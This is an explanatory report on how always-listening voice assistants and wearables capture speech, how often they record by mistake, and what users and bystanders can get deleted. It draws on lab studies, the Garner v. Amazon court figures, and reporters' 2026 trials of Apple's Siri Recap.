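# Always-Listening Devices and the Right to Delete Voice Data

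## How a listening device captures speech and where the copies go

Smart speakers, phones, watches, glasses and some other household products contain a microphone that stays on when nobody is using the device, so that a person across the room can start a request by speaking. In its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, counted 147 million smart speakers sold in 2019 and more than 3 billion smartphones with a built-in voice assistant. Those figures are old, and Amazon (2026) now says that the newest version of its assistant, Alexa, alone has hundreds of millions of customers.

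People use "always on" to describe several kinds of listening device. The most common kind discards nearly everything its microphone picks up and is designed to start recording only after a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". An activation when nobody said the wake word is called a false wake. After either kind of activation, the company usually holds voice data, meaning the audio recording and everything made from it. Most of the dispute about these devices is about retention, which means keeping voice data after the company has answered the request.

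### One request, step by step

Suppose someone says, "Alexa, what's the weather in Austin?" Before they speak, the microphone is already turning sound into numbers, typically 16,000 samples a second. Software writes the samples into a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of memory in which new samples overwrite the oldest ones. According to the EDPB, the buffer holds a few seconds of sound. Nothing in it leaves the device at this stage, and if nobody says the wake word, the sound is soon overwritten.

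A small program called the detector reads the buffer over and over and checks it for the wake word. In 2017 Apple published an unusually full account of the one behind "Hey Siri". It cuts the audio into frames of about a hundredth of a second and feeds roughly twenty frames at a time to a small neural network, which estimates how likely each of about twenty classes of sound is: the pieces of "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech. A further step adds up those estimates along the phrase:

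$$F_{i,t} = \max\{s_i + F_{i,t-1},\; m_{i-1} + F_{i-1,t-1}\} + q_{i,t}$$

Here $q_{i,t}$ is the log score for the $i$-th piece of the phrase at time $t$, $s_i$ is a penalty for staying on that piece for another frame, and $m_{i-1}$ is a penalty for moving to it from the previous piece. Apple derived the penalties from how long each sound lasts in its training data. The value of $F$ for the last piece is the score for the whole phrase, which is high only when the right sounds occur in the right order at a plausible pace.

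If the score exceeds a threshold, the device activates. iPhones ran the test twice, first with a tiny network on a low-power chip and then with a larger one on the main processor. A wake-word device that relies on the cloud then starts streaming audio to the company's servers. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, written for manufacturers who build Alexa into their own products, call for the stream to include the wake word, the request, and the 500 milliseconds of audio before the wake word, which help calibrate for background noise. The request about Austin therefore arrives with any speech picked up in the kitchen during that half second.

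The servers then check for the wake word a second time. "Alex", "Alexis", "election" or an Amazon commercial can set off the detector. If the second check fails, Amazon discards the utterance and, according to its *Enable Wake Word Verification*, instructs the device to close the stream and turn off its blue light. By then, the device has already sent Amazon the triggering word, the half second of audio before it and some of what followed.

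If the wake word passes the check, software transcribes the speech and extracts an intention (get a forecast) and the details needed to carry it out (Austin). If an outside developer's app handles the request, the developer usually gets the intention and details but not the audio, and may keep what it receives. The device reads out the forecast and returns to standby.

The recording and transcript may stay in the company's storage after the exchange ends. A few go to human review, in which employees or contractors listen to recordings or read transcripts to check or label them. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* gives the example of a reviewer who notices that Alexa misheard "Austin" as "Boston". The correction is a label, and engineers use labelled examples to train the next version of the speech model. Amazon describes the share that people review as "extremely small".

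### The detection threshold

The detector produces a score $S$, and engineers choose the threshold $\theta$ at which the device activates. The false-reject rate is $P(S < \theta \mid \text{wake word spoken})$, the share of genuine attempts that fail. The false-accept rate is the number of times per hour that $S \geq \theta$ when nobody said the wake word. Raising $\theta$ increases false rejects and reduces false accepts. No value of $\theta$ eliminates both errors as long as some stray sounds score higher than some mumbled or distant wake words. Apple's larger network achieved a better trade-off than its smaller one across the range of thresholds, but its engineers still had to choose a threshold.

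A missed request annoys the person who made it, but they notice at once and repeat it. A false wake transmits the speech of whoever was talking, and they may never find out unless they see the light. Unsurprisingly, the EDPB finds that developers set a fairly low threshold on the device, so that it almost never misses the wake word, and a stricter one on the server. This works well for avoiding wrong answers but does much less to prevent unwanted transmission, because the device's threshold alone determines whether audio leaves the house.

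A false-alarm rate that seems negligible to one household can still put a great many recordings on a company's servers. Apple wrote that it was trying to measure rates as low as one false alarm a week. At that rate, the 147 million speakers sold in 2019 would wake by mistake about 7.6 billion times a year. This is only an illustration, since Apple's figure is not about those speakers, and researchers have since measured speakers directly.

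A missed request leaves no recording, so Apple had to record people saying "Hey Siri" in kitchens, cars and restaurants. An accidental activation does leave a recording, which engineers can use. Apple sampled live recordings every week to estimate its false-alarm rate. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that it treats an accidental activation like a normal one if its assistant Gemini responds, and that, depending on the user's settings, it uses the data for purposes that include reducing accidental activations. The EDPB recommends that a company delete a mistaken recording as soon as a review finds it, and not use it for any purpose. A company that followed this advice could still count its mistakes but could not train on the recordings.

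### Devices that need no wake word

In *Always On*, Gray (2016) objected to the title phrase as a description of microphone-equipped products and sorted them into those that a person starts by hand, those that start at a wake phrase, and those that transmit constantly, such as baby monitors and home security cameras. These categories still mostly work, but the last group now includes a different kind of product, the continuous-listening device, which processes nearby speech for long periods without a wake word, for example to summarise conversations.

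The Bee Frontier, a wearable, and the Bee Eclipse, which attaches to the back of a phone, are two examples from October 2026. The user switches them on with a button, and software turns the conversations that follow into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. Amazon (2026), which owns Bee, says it processes the audio in real time and then deletes it. The threshold problem hardly arises with these devices because they are meant to capture private conversations, which a kitchen speaker does only by mistake.

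Other triggers involve no speech. Owners can set some of Amazon's Echo speakers to detect smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms or breaking glass. The software again matches an acoustic pattern, so the same trade-off between misses and false alarms presumably applies. Amazon also says users can review and delete "Alexa Emergency Assist audio recordings", so a home-safety feature can evidently store audio too.

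These types are not strictly separate. When a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets the customer make further requests without repeating the wake word.

### On the device or in the cloud

With on-device processing, the phone or speaker analyses the audio, which need not leave the device. With cloud processing, the device sends the audio to the company's servers. In 2017 Apple's last check against false wakes ran on a server, which cancelled the activation if the full speech recogniser transcribed, for example, "Hey Seriously". According to a later account by Apple, by iOS 17 every check ran on the device on recent hardware, including some that used the rest of the sentence to judge whether the person was addressing Siri. This improves on the older design because a false wake caught on the device need never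 reach Apple.

Amazon has moved the other way in at least one respect. *Your Voice Assistant Doesn't Just Mishear You Sometimes*, an article in the small newsletter The BL:UF, reports that in March 2025 the company removed the one setting that kept some Echo recordings off its servers, because its new AI needs the cloud. The latest Echo Dot has a chip for on-device AI, but its stated purpose is to detect conversation better and filter out noise. A buyer can't learn much from the label "on-device" without knowing which step runs there. Amazon also warns that a deletion request may not remove data held on the Echo or the phone, so local storage doesn't guarantee erasure.

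### Seven places where one utterance can survive

The question about Austin, or a remark recorded by mistake, can outlast its answer in seven forms.

| Copy | What it is | What a company says about erasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio file | The recording itself | Amazon lets Alexa users delete recordings or choose not to save them |
| Transcript | The speech as text | Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days even for users who save no recordings |
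| Summary | A shorter account that software writes | Amazon keeps Bee's summaries available after deleting the audio |
| Voiceprint | A numerical description of a voice that software can use to recognise the speaker | Amazon deletes it for users who save no recordings; Apple stores it on the device |
| Labelled training set | Examples with reviewers' corrections | Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity |
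| Backups | Spare copies in case of failure | Google holds even temporary chats for 72 hours, partly for this reason |
| Model weights | The numbers inside a model that training adjusts | Amazon may go on using systems it trained on data that the user has since deleted |

A button marked "delete" might erase any combination of the seven copies, and companies use several quite different ones. Alexa's option to save no recordings removes the audio and the voiceprint but leaves the transcript for a month. The Indian version of Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) describes one setting for audio, which users have to turn on, and another for transcripts, which is on by default. Bee deletes the audio and keeps the text, and Amazon says that only the customer can see the transcripts and summaries. That arrangement gives a lot of protection to someone who worries about a company recognising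 their voice, but almost none to someone who worries about the customer quoting them.

Amazon may still use data to personalise Alexa's responses while it processes a request to delete that data. Meta promises to delete false wakes within 90 days of detecting them. If storage is on and Meta's systems don't detect a false wake, the company may keep the recording for up to a year, the same limit as for ordinary recordings.

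Recordings in the labelled training set are harder to delete because they may no longer be linked to an account. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and Amazon says that deletion may not remove "de-identified" copies. Gray thought this kind of de-linking was a good compromise, and gave the example of Apple, which filed Siri recordings under a random identifier and later removed the identifier so that nobody could link the voice to a person. The EDPB is more doubtful, because both the words and the sound of a voice can identify the speaker. If the EDPB is right, de-linking can leave people worse off, because the recording may still identify them but the company can no longer find it when they ask for its deletion.

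The EDPB says a company must stop training on a person's data once they withdraw consent, but need not delete a model it has already trained. It warns that attackers can sometimes recover personal data from trained models, and tells companies to reduce that risk. Two remedies would go further. Machine unlearning, which researchers have tried with speech models, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is an order from a regulator or court to destroy models that a company built from unlawfully held data.

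### Registrants and bystanders

Most of the settings described so far belong to one person, the registrant, who set up the device and accepted its terms. A bystander is anyone else within range of the microphone, including guests, strangers and household members who never accepted the terms. The EDPB instead divides people into registered users, unregistered users who knowingly talk to the device, and accidental users, who set it off without realising and can also be registrants.

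The request history and the delete button are in the registrant's account, so a guest whose remark set off the speaker has to ask the host, assuming either of them knows it happened. This is the normal case with continuous-listening devices. In *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*, Bishop (2026) reported a complaint from Jeff Williams, a former Amazon Web Services security engineer, that Bee's consent prompt and indicator light notify the wearer but not the other people in the conversation. Amazon pointed to reminders that users should ask permission, and to automatic shutoff. The reminders depend on the wearer acting on them. The shutoff, by Amazon's description, is a setting that turns the device off after a period without sound, so it doesn't protect a person who is still talking.

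To give bystanders the same controls, a company would need some way to tell a guest's recordings from the host's, and the obvious way is to make a voiceprint of the guest. The EDPB wants companies to get explicit consent before they identify anyone this way. It also warns that without some check on whose voice is in a recording, anybody near a speaker could erase other people's data. A deletion right, a legal entitlement to have a company erase one's personal data on request, may therefore be hardest to exercise for bystanders, who agreed to less than the host did.

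### Do not record, delete, do not train

People who object to always-listening devices tend to conflate three demands: that a company not record them, that it delete what it has recorded, and that it not train on the recordings. A company can meet any one of these without meeting the other two.

Preventing recording depends on what happens at the microphone. The button on an Echo that cuts power to the microphones prevents all recording, but it also disables the voice assistant. A stricter activation threshold or a better on-device check prevents some recordings. Prevention is probably the demand that matters most for bystanders who never learn they were recorded, since they will never send a deletion request.

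A user may delete a recording too late to keep it out of a model. If a company trains a model in March on a recording that the user deletes in April, the model remains after the recording is gone. A training exclusion, which is a rule or setting that bars a company from using voice data to build or improve models, would have prevented this. It applies whether or not the company stores the data, so a company can keep a recording for years for the user to look back at without training on it. Google's temporary chats have such an exclusion. Google stores them for 72 hours and does not train its models on them.

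Whether users can choose among the demands depends on a company's settings. Amazon lets users control whether their recordings are used to improve its services, and also lets them delete the recordings. When storage is on for Meta's glasses, recordings and transcripts are available for product improvement, but when it is off, Meta deletes them right after processing and the user has no log. Wearers therefore can't keep a history of their requests while excluding it from training. The EDPB wants a separate opt-in for each purpose.

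## Tests of how often devices record by mistake

The demand not to be recorded matters more if devices often record people who never said the wake word. In 2020, two teams measured how often this happens by playing speech to ordinary smart speakers and watching for their lights to come on. Both tests are dated because the companies have since replaced much of the software, but they are still the best public evidence of what activates speakers by mistake and how long they then record.

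### Television played to a row of speakers

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, put seven speakers in a sound-insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, a little over a million words. They did this twice in the US and twice in the UK. To detect activations, they filmed the speakers' lights and checked network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, the log of recordings in the user's account. They counted an activation as a false wake if the subtitles around it didn't contain the wake word.

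In the American runs, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana had 54 distinct false wakes, an older Echo Dot that woke at "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. The team counted a false wake once even if it happened in both runs, so 54 in 268 hours works out to between one every five hours and one every two and a half, depending on how many recurred. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 0.95 an hour, is for the worst pairing of a speaker and a show (the same Echo Dot and the teen drama *Riverdale*). Another widely quoted range, 1.5 to 19 a day, comes from Dubois and colleagues' preliminary findings, which the team replaced in July 2020 after improving its analysis.

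Most false wakes were short. On most devices, the light stayed on for a median of four seconds or less, but in the longest tenth of the HomePod's false wakes it stayed on for ten seconds or more. At the average pace of the shows, ten seconds is about 22 words, enough to reveal a diagnosis or a sum of money. The account logs matched the camera footage almost perfectly, but in four cases a light came on and no recording appeared in the log. In three of those, the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. Such cases were rare, but an owner can't delete a recording that the log doesn't list.

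Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor on each speaker's indicator. They used 24-hour samples of television, news and collections of recorded speech, and played each sample twice. They then replayed the ten seconds around every suspected false wake ten times, and two reviewers threw out any that contained the wake word or a relative of it, such as "Alexander". These are their counts for the English-language assistants, over 12 days of audio:

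| Wake word | False wakes | Something that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 99 | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 77 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 57 | a ringing phone |
| Echo | 43 | "Eddard", a character's name |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 16 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 8 | "a city" |

The two studies disagree about which devices are worst. The HomePod did very well in one and badly in the other, and the studies ranked the wake words "Echo" and "Alexa" in opposite order. Differences in how false wakes held up on replay may partly explain this. Schönherr and colleagues counted a false wake only if it happened again at least once in ten tries, whereas most of those that Dubois and colleagues found recurred in fewer than a quarter of their plays. A speaker whose false wakes mostly don't repeat would look good under the first method and bad under the second, and Schönherr's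 team found that Apple's were less repeatable than Amazon's or Google's. Neither ranking is a strong reason to pick one wake word over another.

Dubois and colleagues often couldn't reproduce a false wake by reading the show's subtitles aloud. They noticed more false wakes with unclear speech, heavy accents, singing and the Spanish dialogue in *Narcos*. If the same is true in homes, households that don't speak clear English near the device are recorded by mistake more often than the averages suggest.

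### False wake words from a dictionary

Schönherr and colleagues also asked whether they could predict false wakes without waiting for them. They broke words into phones, the smallest units of speech sound, and measured how far a candidate was from the wake word by the edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{s \cdot S + d \cdot D + i \cdot I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of phones to substitute, delete and insert, $N$ is the total number of phones, and $s$, $d$ and $i$ are the weights of the three kinds of edit. To find good weights, the team played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and recorded 826 cases in which a word woke an assistant. The best fit was $s = 1.46$, $d = 1.30$ and $i = 0.24$, which means that an extra sound affects the detector much less than a missing or altered one. A refined version also accounted for which phones changed,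 since swapping one vowel for another matters less than swapping a vowel for a consonant.

The team then tested the distance measure on wake words left out of the fitting. Of the 100 dictionary words ranked closest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker, compared with 17 of the 100 ranked closest when every edit counted equally. For "Alexa", the numbers were 24 and 9. When the team applied the method to transcripts of real dinner parties, it found "fresh parmesan" as a near match for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri".

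This gives manufacturers a way to find some, but not all, of their detector's mistakes without using anyone's household recordings. Before fitting the weights, the team set aside 571 of the 826 cases because no choice of weights ranked the word among the 500 nearest to the wake word.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory test of the assistants on sale in 2025 and 2026. There is recent evidence that false wakes still happen. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) analysed utterances that a mobile assistant had failed to handle. Unintended activations made up 71% of the distinct utterances in the labelled set, and often contained longer fragments of background speech. Since the set includes only failures and counts repeated utterances once, the 71% doesn't measure how often a given phone wakes by mistake. In October 2026, TechSpot ran the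 headline *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026), about a case that began with a user's complaint on Reddit.

### Amazon's figures

The best recent numbers come from Garner v. Amazon, a lawsuit over recordings brought by Alexa owners and people who live with them. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (March 2026) puts the number of times an Alexa device decides whether to wake at about 2.4 million a month, with about one false wake per million decisions. It also mentions plaintiffs' evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month, and a rate of about 1% of recordings. These figures are not trial findings, and the court had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour because it was deciding whether the case could be decided without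 a trial.

The figures do at least fit together:

$$2{,}400{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2.4 \text{ false wakes a month}$$

This is within the range of one to three. If 2.4 false wakes a month are 1% of a device's recordings, the device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day, which is plausible for a speaker used for timers and music. All the figures may well come from the same Amazon data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

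A false-wake rate of one in a million sounds negligible mainly because a device makes so many decisions. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 2.4 million decisions a month is nearly one a second. The rate also depends on what the company counts as a decision. Apple's detector, described earlier, processes about a hundred frames of audio a second. If Amazon counted decisions at that rate, the same 2.4 false wakes a month would become one in 108 million, with no gain in privacy.

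For a household, the chance of being recorded by mistake at least once is more informative. If false wakes were independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a month would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{2{,}400{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-2.4} \approx 91\%$$

Even a device with a tenth of the average rate would have a 94% chance of at least one false wake within a year. False wakes aren't independent, since one television advert or one name can cause a run of them, so the true percentages are somewhat lower. The court expected large differences between homes, and remarked that a household that includes someone named Alexa or owns a Lexus might have false wakes daily. Even so, it's hard to find assumptions under which most long-term owners never have one. Amazon described false wakes internally as "exceedingly rare", but the court notes that the company declined to call them "very rare" in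 public because most people would eventually experience one.

At 2.4 false wakes per device a month, 100 million devices would produce 240 million a month, or about 2.9 billion a year. At one to three per device, the total would be 100 to 300 million a month. The 100 million is a round number for illustration, but Schönherr and colleagues cite Amazon's 2019 statement that it had sold more than that many devices with Alexa. In Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), the market research firm Parks Associates says that half of US internet households own a smart speaker or smart display.

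The plaintiffs' evidence cited in the order suggests "hundreds of millions" of false wakes since Alexa's introduction in 2014, but at the rates found in these tests, 100 million devices would produce that many within a few months. Perhaps the total covers only some devices or some years, or many of the devices that Amazon sold are unused. Until someone explains the gap, the rate per device is a safer number to use than any worldwide total.

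### Hours of television and months at home

The laboratory rates look much worse than Amazon's. Schönherr and colleagues played 288 hours of audio twice and found 99 false wakes for "Alexa". That is between 0.17 and 0.34 an hour, depending on how many happened on both plays. At that rate, a speaker would reach 2.4 false wakes after 7 to 14 hours of such audio, or 14 to 28 minutes a day over a month. Most households with a television presumably have it on for longer than that.

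The laboratory rates are per hour of speech, while Amazon's is per month. Converting between them requires the number of hours of speech a device hears in a month, which neither the laboratory papers nor the court order gives. These figures are therefore not enough to conclude that Amazon's figure is too low, or that its detector has improved by any particular factor. A month at home includes nights, working hours and silence, whereas the devices tested in the laboratory heard near-constant talk from a metre away, often from actors whispering or shouting.

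The studies may also measure different things. The laboratory teams counted every time a light came on, even if the company's servers then rejected the wake word. It is unclear from the order whether Amazon's false wakes include those rejected activations. If they don't, this alone could account for a factor of about two, because Schönherr and colleagues found that the server check caught only about half of the false wakes, depending on the wake word. Their exclusion of words like "Alexander" has the opposite effect, lowering their count, since a parent calling a son of that name would surely regard the recording as a mistake.

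Any company would also have difficulty counting false wakes, because one that gets past both checks looks like an ordinary request until a person or other software recognises it as a mistake. Amazon's rate must therefore be an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how the company finds the mistakes its detectors missed.

### Second checks and what they miss

Companies run a second check after the device's own detector. In Schönherr and colleagues' tests, Cortana's servers rejected all but 8 of 197 false activations, but around half got through for other wake words. An Echo still sent Amazon at least one or two seconds of sound when an activation was rejected, and could easily send ten or more when it was accepted.

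Schönherr and colleagues favoured running the full check on the device, as Apple now does on recent hardware. This takes more of the device's computing power. On the first Echo, wake word detection alone used about half of the processor's time, with a model smaller than two megabytes.

Amazon also keeps acoustic fingerprints of adverts so that a commercial containing the word "Alexa" doesn't activate its speakers. The Echo that the team took apart held 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones a week. But the device also periodically reported to Amazon which fingerprints it had matched. The researchers warned that these reports could help build a profile of what a household watches, though they didn't show that Amazon had done this.

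A newer kind of check examines the whole sentence. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a test of one such check at Samsung, using 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of them unintended. A language model received the transcript and information about the sound and context, and the system blocked the response if the model was confident enough that nobody had meant to call the assistant. With the required confidence set at 0.85, the model alone caught 55% of the false wakes but also blocked 21% of genuine requests made in noise or other difficult conditions. At 0.95, it caught only 3% of the false wakes.

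The Samsung team then added a memory of past mistakes, which the system infers when people react by, for example, saying "stop" or repeating a request that it ignored. With the threshold at 0.90, this version caught 41% of the false wakes and blocked 6.5% of genuine requests in difficult conditions, or 2% in clean audio. These results probably overstate the system's accuracy a little, because some of the test interactions had also supplied the patterns in the memory.

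Whether trading 41% for 6.5% is worthwhile depends on how common false wakes are. They made up over a third of Samsung's test set, but only 1% of recordings on the average device in the Garner figures, or 2.4 out of 240 a month. On that device, the same check would stop about one false wake a month and block between 5 and 15 genuine requests. This calculation mixes two companies' products, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but even a considerably better classifier would block more genuine requests than false wakes. This is probably the main reason companies tolerate false wakes. Someone who thinks one recorded argument is worse than having to repeat fifteen requests for a timer could reasonably prefer to use the check.

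Saraswat and colleagues' check also comes after the software has transcribed the speech, so it stops the assistant from answering but doesn't prevent the recording. If the company keeps the audio, the check may leave the household worse informed, because an unexpected answer is one way people find out that a speaker has been listening.

### Stricter thresholds and better wake words

A stricter threshold on the device prevents recording. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined scored each sound from 0 to 1 and woke above 0.57. It treated scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and uploaded nothing. Amazon lowered the threshold to 0.43 during music or a call, presumably because the owner's voice is harder to pick out then. The device therefore woke most easily when there was the most other sound around it.

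Since April 2020 Google has let users adjust the sensitivity of its assistant to balance missed requests against false wakes. That seems better than one threshold for everybody, because a person who lives alone and a family with a daughter called Alexis have different problems. But whoever controls the settings also chooses for visitors.

Schönherr and colleagues recommended two-word wake phrases, which add about one syllable. In their dictionary test, however, the short word "Echo" had fewer false wakes than "Hey Cortana", so how much a phrase differs from common speech also seems to matter. This can change with the language. For example, Mandarin speakers who say *dàgē* ("big brother") are liable to wake an Echo.

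### Mute switches and blockers

A mute switch disables the assistant and is also inconvenient to use. Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Blackout and Obfuscator*, interviewed 30 people in 24 households and had them try the mute button, a remote-controlled power outlet, and a gadget that jams the microphone with ultrasound. All the participants found the mute button the least convenient because they had to walk over to it. The outlet worked from across the room, but people had to wait for the speaker to restart. The jammer took up space and made some owners worry about their pets. Participants were reacting to demonstrations of about 90 minutes, so the study doesn't show how often people would use any of the three.

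Some participants also trusted the outlet and the jammer more than the mute button, because the speaker's manufacturer hadn't made either one. Schönherr and colleagues suggested a spoken alternative in which the user tells Alexa to ignore them until they say "Alexa" three times. This would keep the device hands-free and make false wakes very rare, though people would still have to trust the manufacturer's software.

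In *The Smart² Speaker Blocker*, Olade, Champion and colleagues (2019) sealed an Echo Dot's microphone off from the room. A separate computer listened instead and played speech to the Echo only if it passed the user's filters. They reported that, in ten homes over two weeks, the system blocked 91.8% of the phrases containing words that users had marked as sensitive, but their counts, 959 blocked out of 1,121, come to about 86%. The computer needed roughly a fifth of a second to process a phrase and then had to play all of it aloud, so every request took about twice as long to reach the Echo. The system also put a second always-listening microphone in the room, although this one had no connection to the internet.

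## Tests of devices that listen all day

Continuous-listening devices are designed to process conversation, so counting false wakes would reveal little about them. Whose conversations they process and what data remains afterwards matter more.

The best-documented case is two Apple Watch features announced in September 2026. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations throughout the day. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer presses a button twice. Both need an Apple Watch Series 12 or Ultra 4 and a recent iPhone. Apple released the first test version to developers on November 3, according to *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026). By early December it had given no firm date for a wider release.

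### From the watch to the cloud and back

When Siri Recap is on, software on the watch listens for any speech rather than a wake word. Apple says that when the software detects speech, the audio goes into the Secure Exclave, a walled-off part of the chip that the operating system and apps can't read. The watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the matching compartment on the wearer's iPhone. The phone decrypts it, transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, removing filler words, repetition and anything that suggests tone. Apple says the devices delete the audio immediately after processing it.

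The phone then sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI tasks. It also sends some context, such as calendar events and the wearer's city, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). A model on the servers writes a short summary and sends it back encrypted to the wearer's Siri app. Apple says that the servers store nothing, that nobody at the company can read the data, and that outside experts can verify this.

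The television dialogue that Dubois and colleagues played to their speakers runs at 7,500 to 8,000 words an hour. At that pace, the phone could send almost 4,000 words from an hour of talk to the cloud and stay within Apple's description of "less than half." The summary that comes back is much shorter.

Live Rewind works more like a smart speaker's ring buffer, but the wearer triggers it by double-pressing the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch. The watch and phone then transcribe the last 15 seconds word for word, without using the cloud. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

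Apple says there is nothing to "share, forward, or produce if requested by any party", because no recording exists. Bot Mutiny reports that Joseph Cox, a reporter at 404 Media, called a similar line in the Watch app disingenuous, because Apple's other documents describe devices that record audio and then delete it. Apple is equally imprecise about transcripts, saying that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript" but later on the same page that the iPhone transcribes the conversation. Apple evidently means that no audio or full transcript is kept. However, a summary is kept, and an employer, a spouse or a court could ask the wearer for it.

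### Reporters' trials

In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) describes wearing a Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap on all day. On the Monday, he chatted with a barista who had no idea that the watch was listening. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared that included the barista's method for getting a video game cheaply. Cox then sat typing in a corner while the watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox hadn't consciously heard some of these details. Over the weekend, the watch had also summarised his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room.

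Apple says that Siri Recap uses signals such as the length and clarity of speech to favour the wearer's own conversations over those of passers-by. Cox concluded that it doesn't work this way in practice. But the café result may partly reflect the intended design, because Apple also says that the feature summarises whichever conversation is most audible to the wearer, such as a lecture in a quiet room. If the wearer is silent and the barista is talking, the barista's conversation is the most audible. When Cox asked about the strangers, Apple repeated this description, according to Bot Mutiny, which mentions no promise of a fix. The phone call in another room is harder to explain, unless the home was otherwise silent.

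Apple could exclude most strangers by summarising only conversations in which the wearer speaks, though this would also rule out lectures. The watch would presumably have to recognise the wearer's voice, which is less troubling than recognising a guest's because the wearer has accepted the terms.

Natalie Lung of Bloomberg used both features for a week and had an experience similar to Cox's. *Siri Recap im Alltagstest* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that the watch summarised conversations in an open-plan office that Lung took no part in, and that Lung noticed this only later, in the Siri app. A CNN reporter used Siri Recap for several weeks and published an account on November 27, also available as IT Brief New Zealand's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026). The accidental summaries in this case were of private conversations, which Siri Recap captured because it stays on until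 the wearer turns it off.

The summaries also contained errors. One misstated a health detail from a conversation between the CNN reporter and the reporter's husband. Another described the reporter as producing a musical in Los Angeles, when a friend had been talking about an acquaintance. The app showed dialogue from television and video games in the same format as real conversations. In Lung's test, one note combined several consecutive short conversations and mixed together statements from different colleagues. Cox's partner said the summary of the therapy session was inaccurate.

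Apple keeps the summaries vague on purpose, but it is hard to predict which details they will include. When Lung had the watch listen to Apple's quarterly earnings call, it produced 16 bullet points that left out the company's new folding phone and its repeated remarks about supply shortages. Yet the summary from the café included the city where the girlfriend's family lived. Bystanders therefore can't rely on the vagueness to keep identifying details out.

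In these trials, two reporters found several clear cases of Siri Recap summarising people who weren't talking to the wearer. This shows that it can happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the nearby conversations that the watch didn't summarise. Cox also chose to have it listen all day, while other people may limit it to work hours or one location. Apple may change the software before most customers get it.

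The reporters also had no good way to check the summaries. The devices had already deleted the audio, so the only evidence of an error was someone's memory of the conversation. The laboratory teams in the previous section knew every word they had played. A similar test of these devices would be simple, and it would give the rate that the reporters' trials can't. Testers could play scripted conversations, each containing a few invented facts, at several distances from a silent wearer and see which facts appear in the app.

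### What a bystander could delete

Suppose the barista finds out a few days later and wants the summary deleted. If Apple's design works as the company describes, the audio and full transcript exist only during processing, the servers keep no copy, and the features don't identify speakers. Apple also says it doesn't train its models on the data. The speech would then survive only in the summary in the customer's Siri app, any Live Rewind text the customer saved, and anything the customer copied elsewhere.

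Apple couldn't do much with a request from the barista. It doesn't hold the keys to summaries that sync through iCloud, and even if it did, the summaries have no speaker labels to search by. Only the customer can delete the summary, and doing so also removes it from their other devices. The barista would have to work out which of the day's customers was wearing a new Apple Watch with Siri Recap on, find that person again and persuade them to delete the summary. Cox's partner was in a much better position, because they lived with the wearer and could see the summary on the watch.

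The summary may already be gone when the barista asks, because Apple says wearers can set summaries to delete automatically after up to seven days unless they save them. Bot Mutiny gives the choices as one, three or seven days. Those periods are short compared with the year that Meta may keep a recording from its glasses, but they still give the wearer plenty of time to export the text to Notes or another app, where the limit presumably no longer applies.

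Exporting a recap can give another company a copy. Cox mentions a man in New York who, according to the *New York Times*, put his phone face down on the table during dates and uploaded the transcripts to Claude, an AI chatbot. If a wearer did the same with a recap, the chatbot's rules on retention and training would apply to that copy. The other person on the date would then need to ask two parties to delete their data, and might not know that either had any.

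Some bystanders would rather have a summary corrected than deleted. The wearer can edit it, but if the wearer and the bystander disagree about what was said, there is no audio to check. Erasing the audio immediately prevents anyone from replaying a person's words, but it also removes the best evidence against a false account of them. Losing that evidence could easily matter more to someone whose employer reads a garbled summary of a meeting.

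The best defence of Apple's design is probably the company's own comparison of a summary to notes that someone might jot down after a conversation. People have always been free to write down what a friend told them, and few would give the friend a right to destroy those notes. The comparison works fairly well for a chat between two people but badly for Cox's afternoon in the café, because nobody jots down a conversation they didn't notice. In *Watch what you say*, Whittaker (2026) interviewed Em, a privacy technologist, who accepts that anyone can take notes on every conversation but objects that this technology makes it normal "at all time and in every context".

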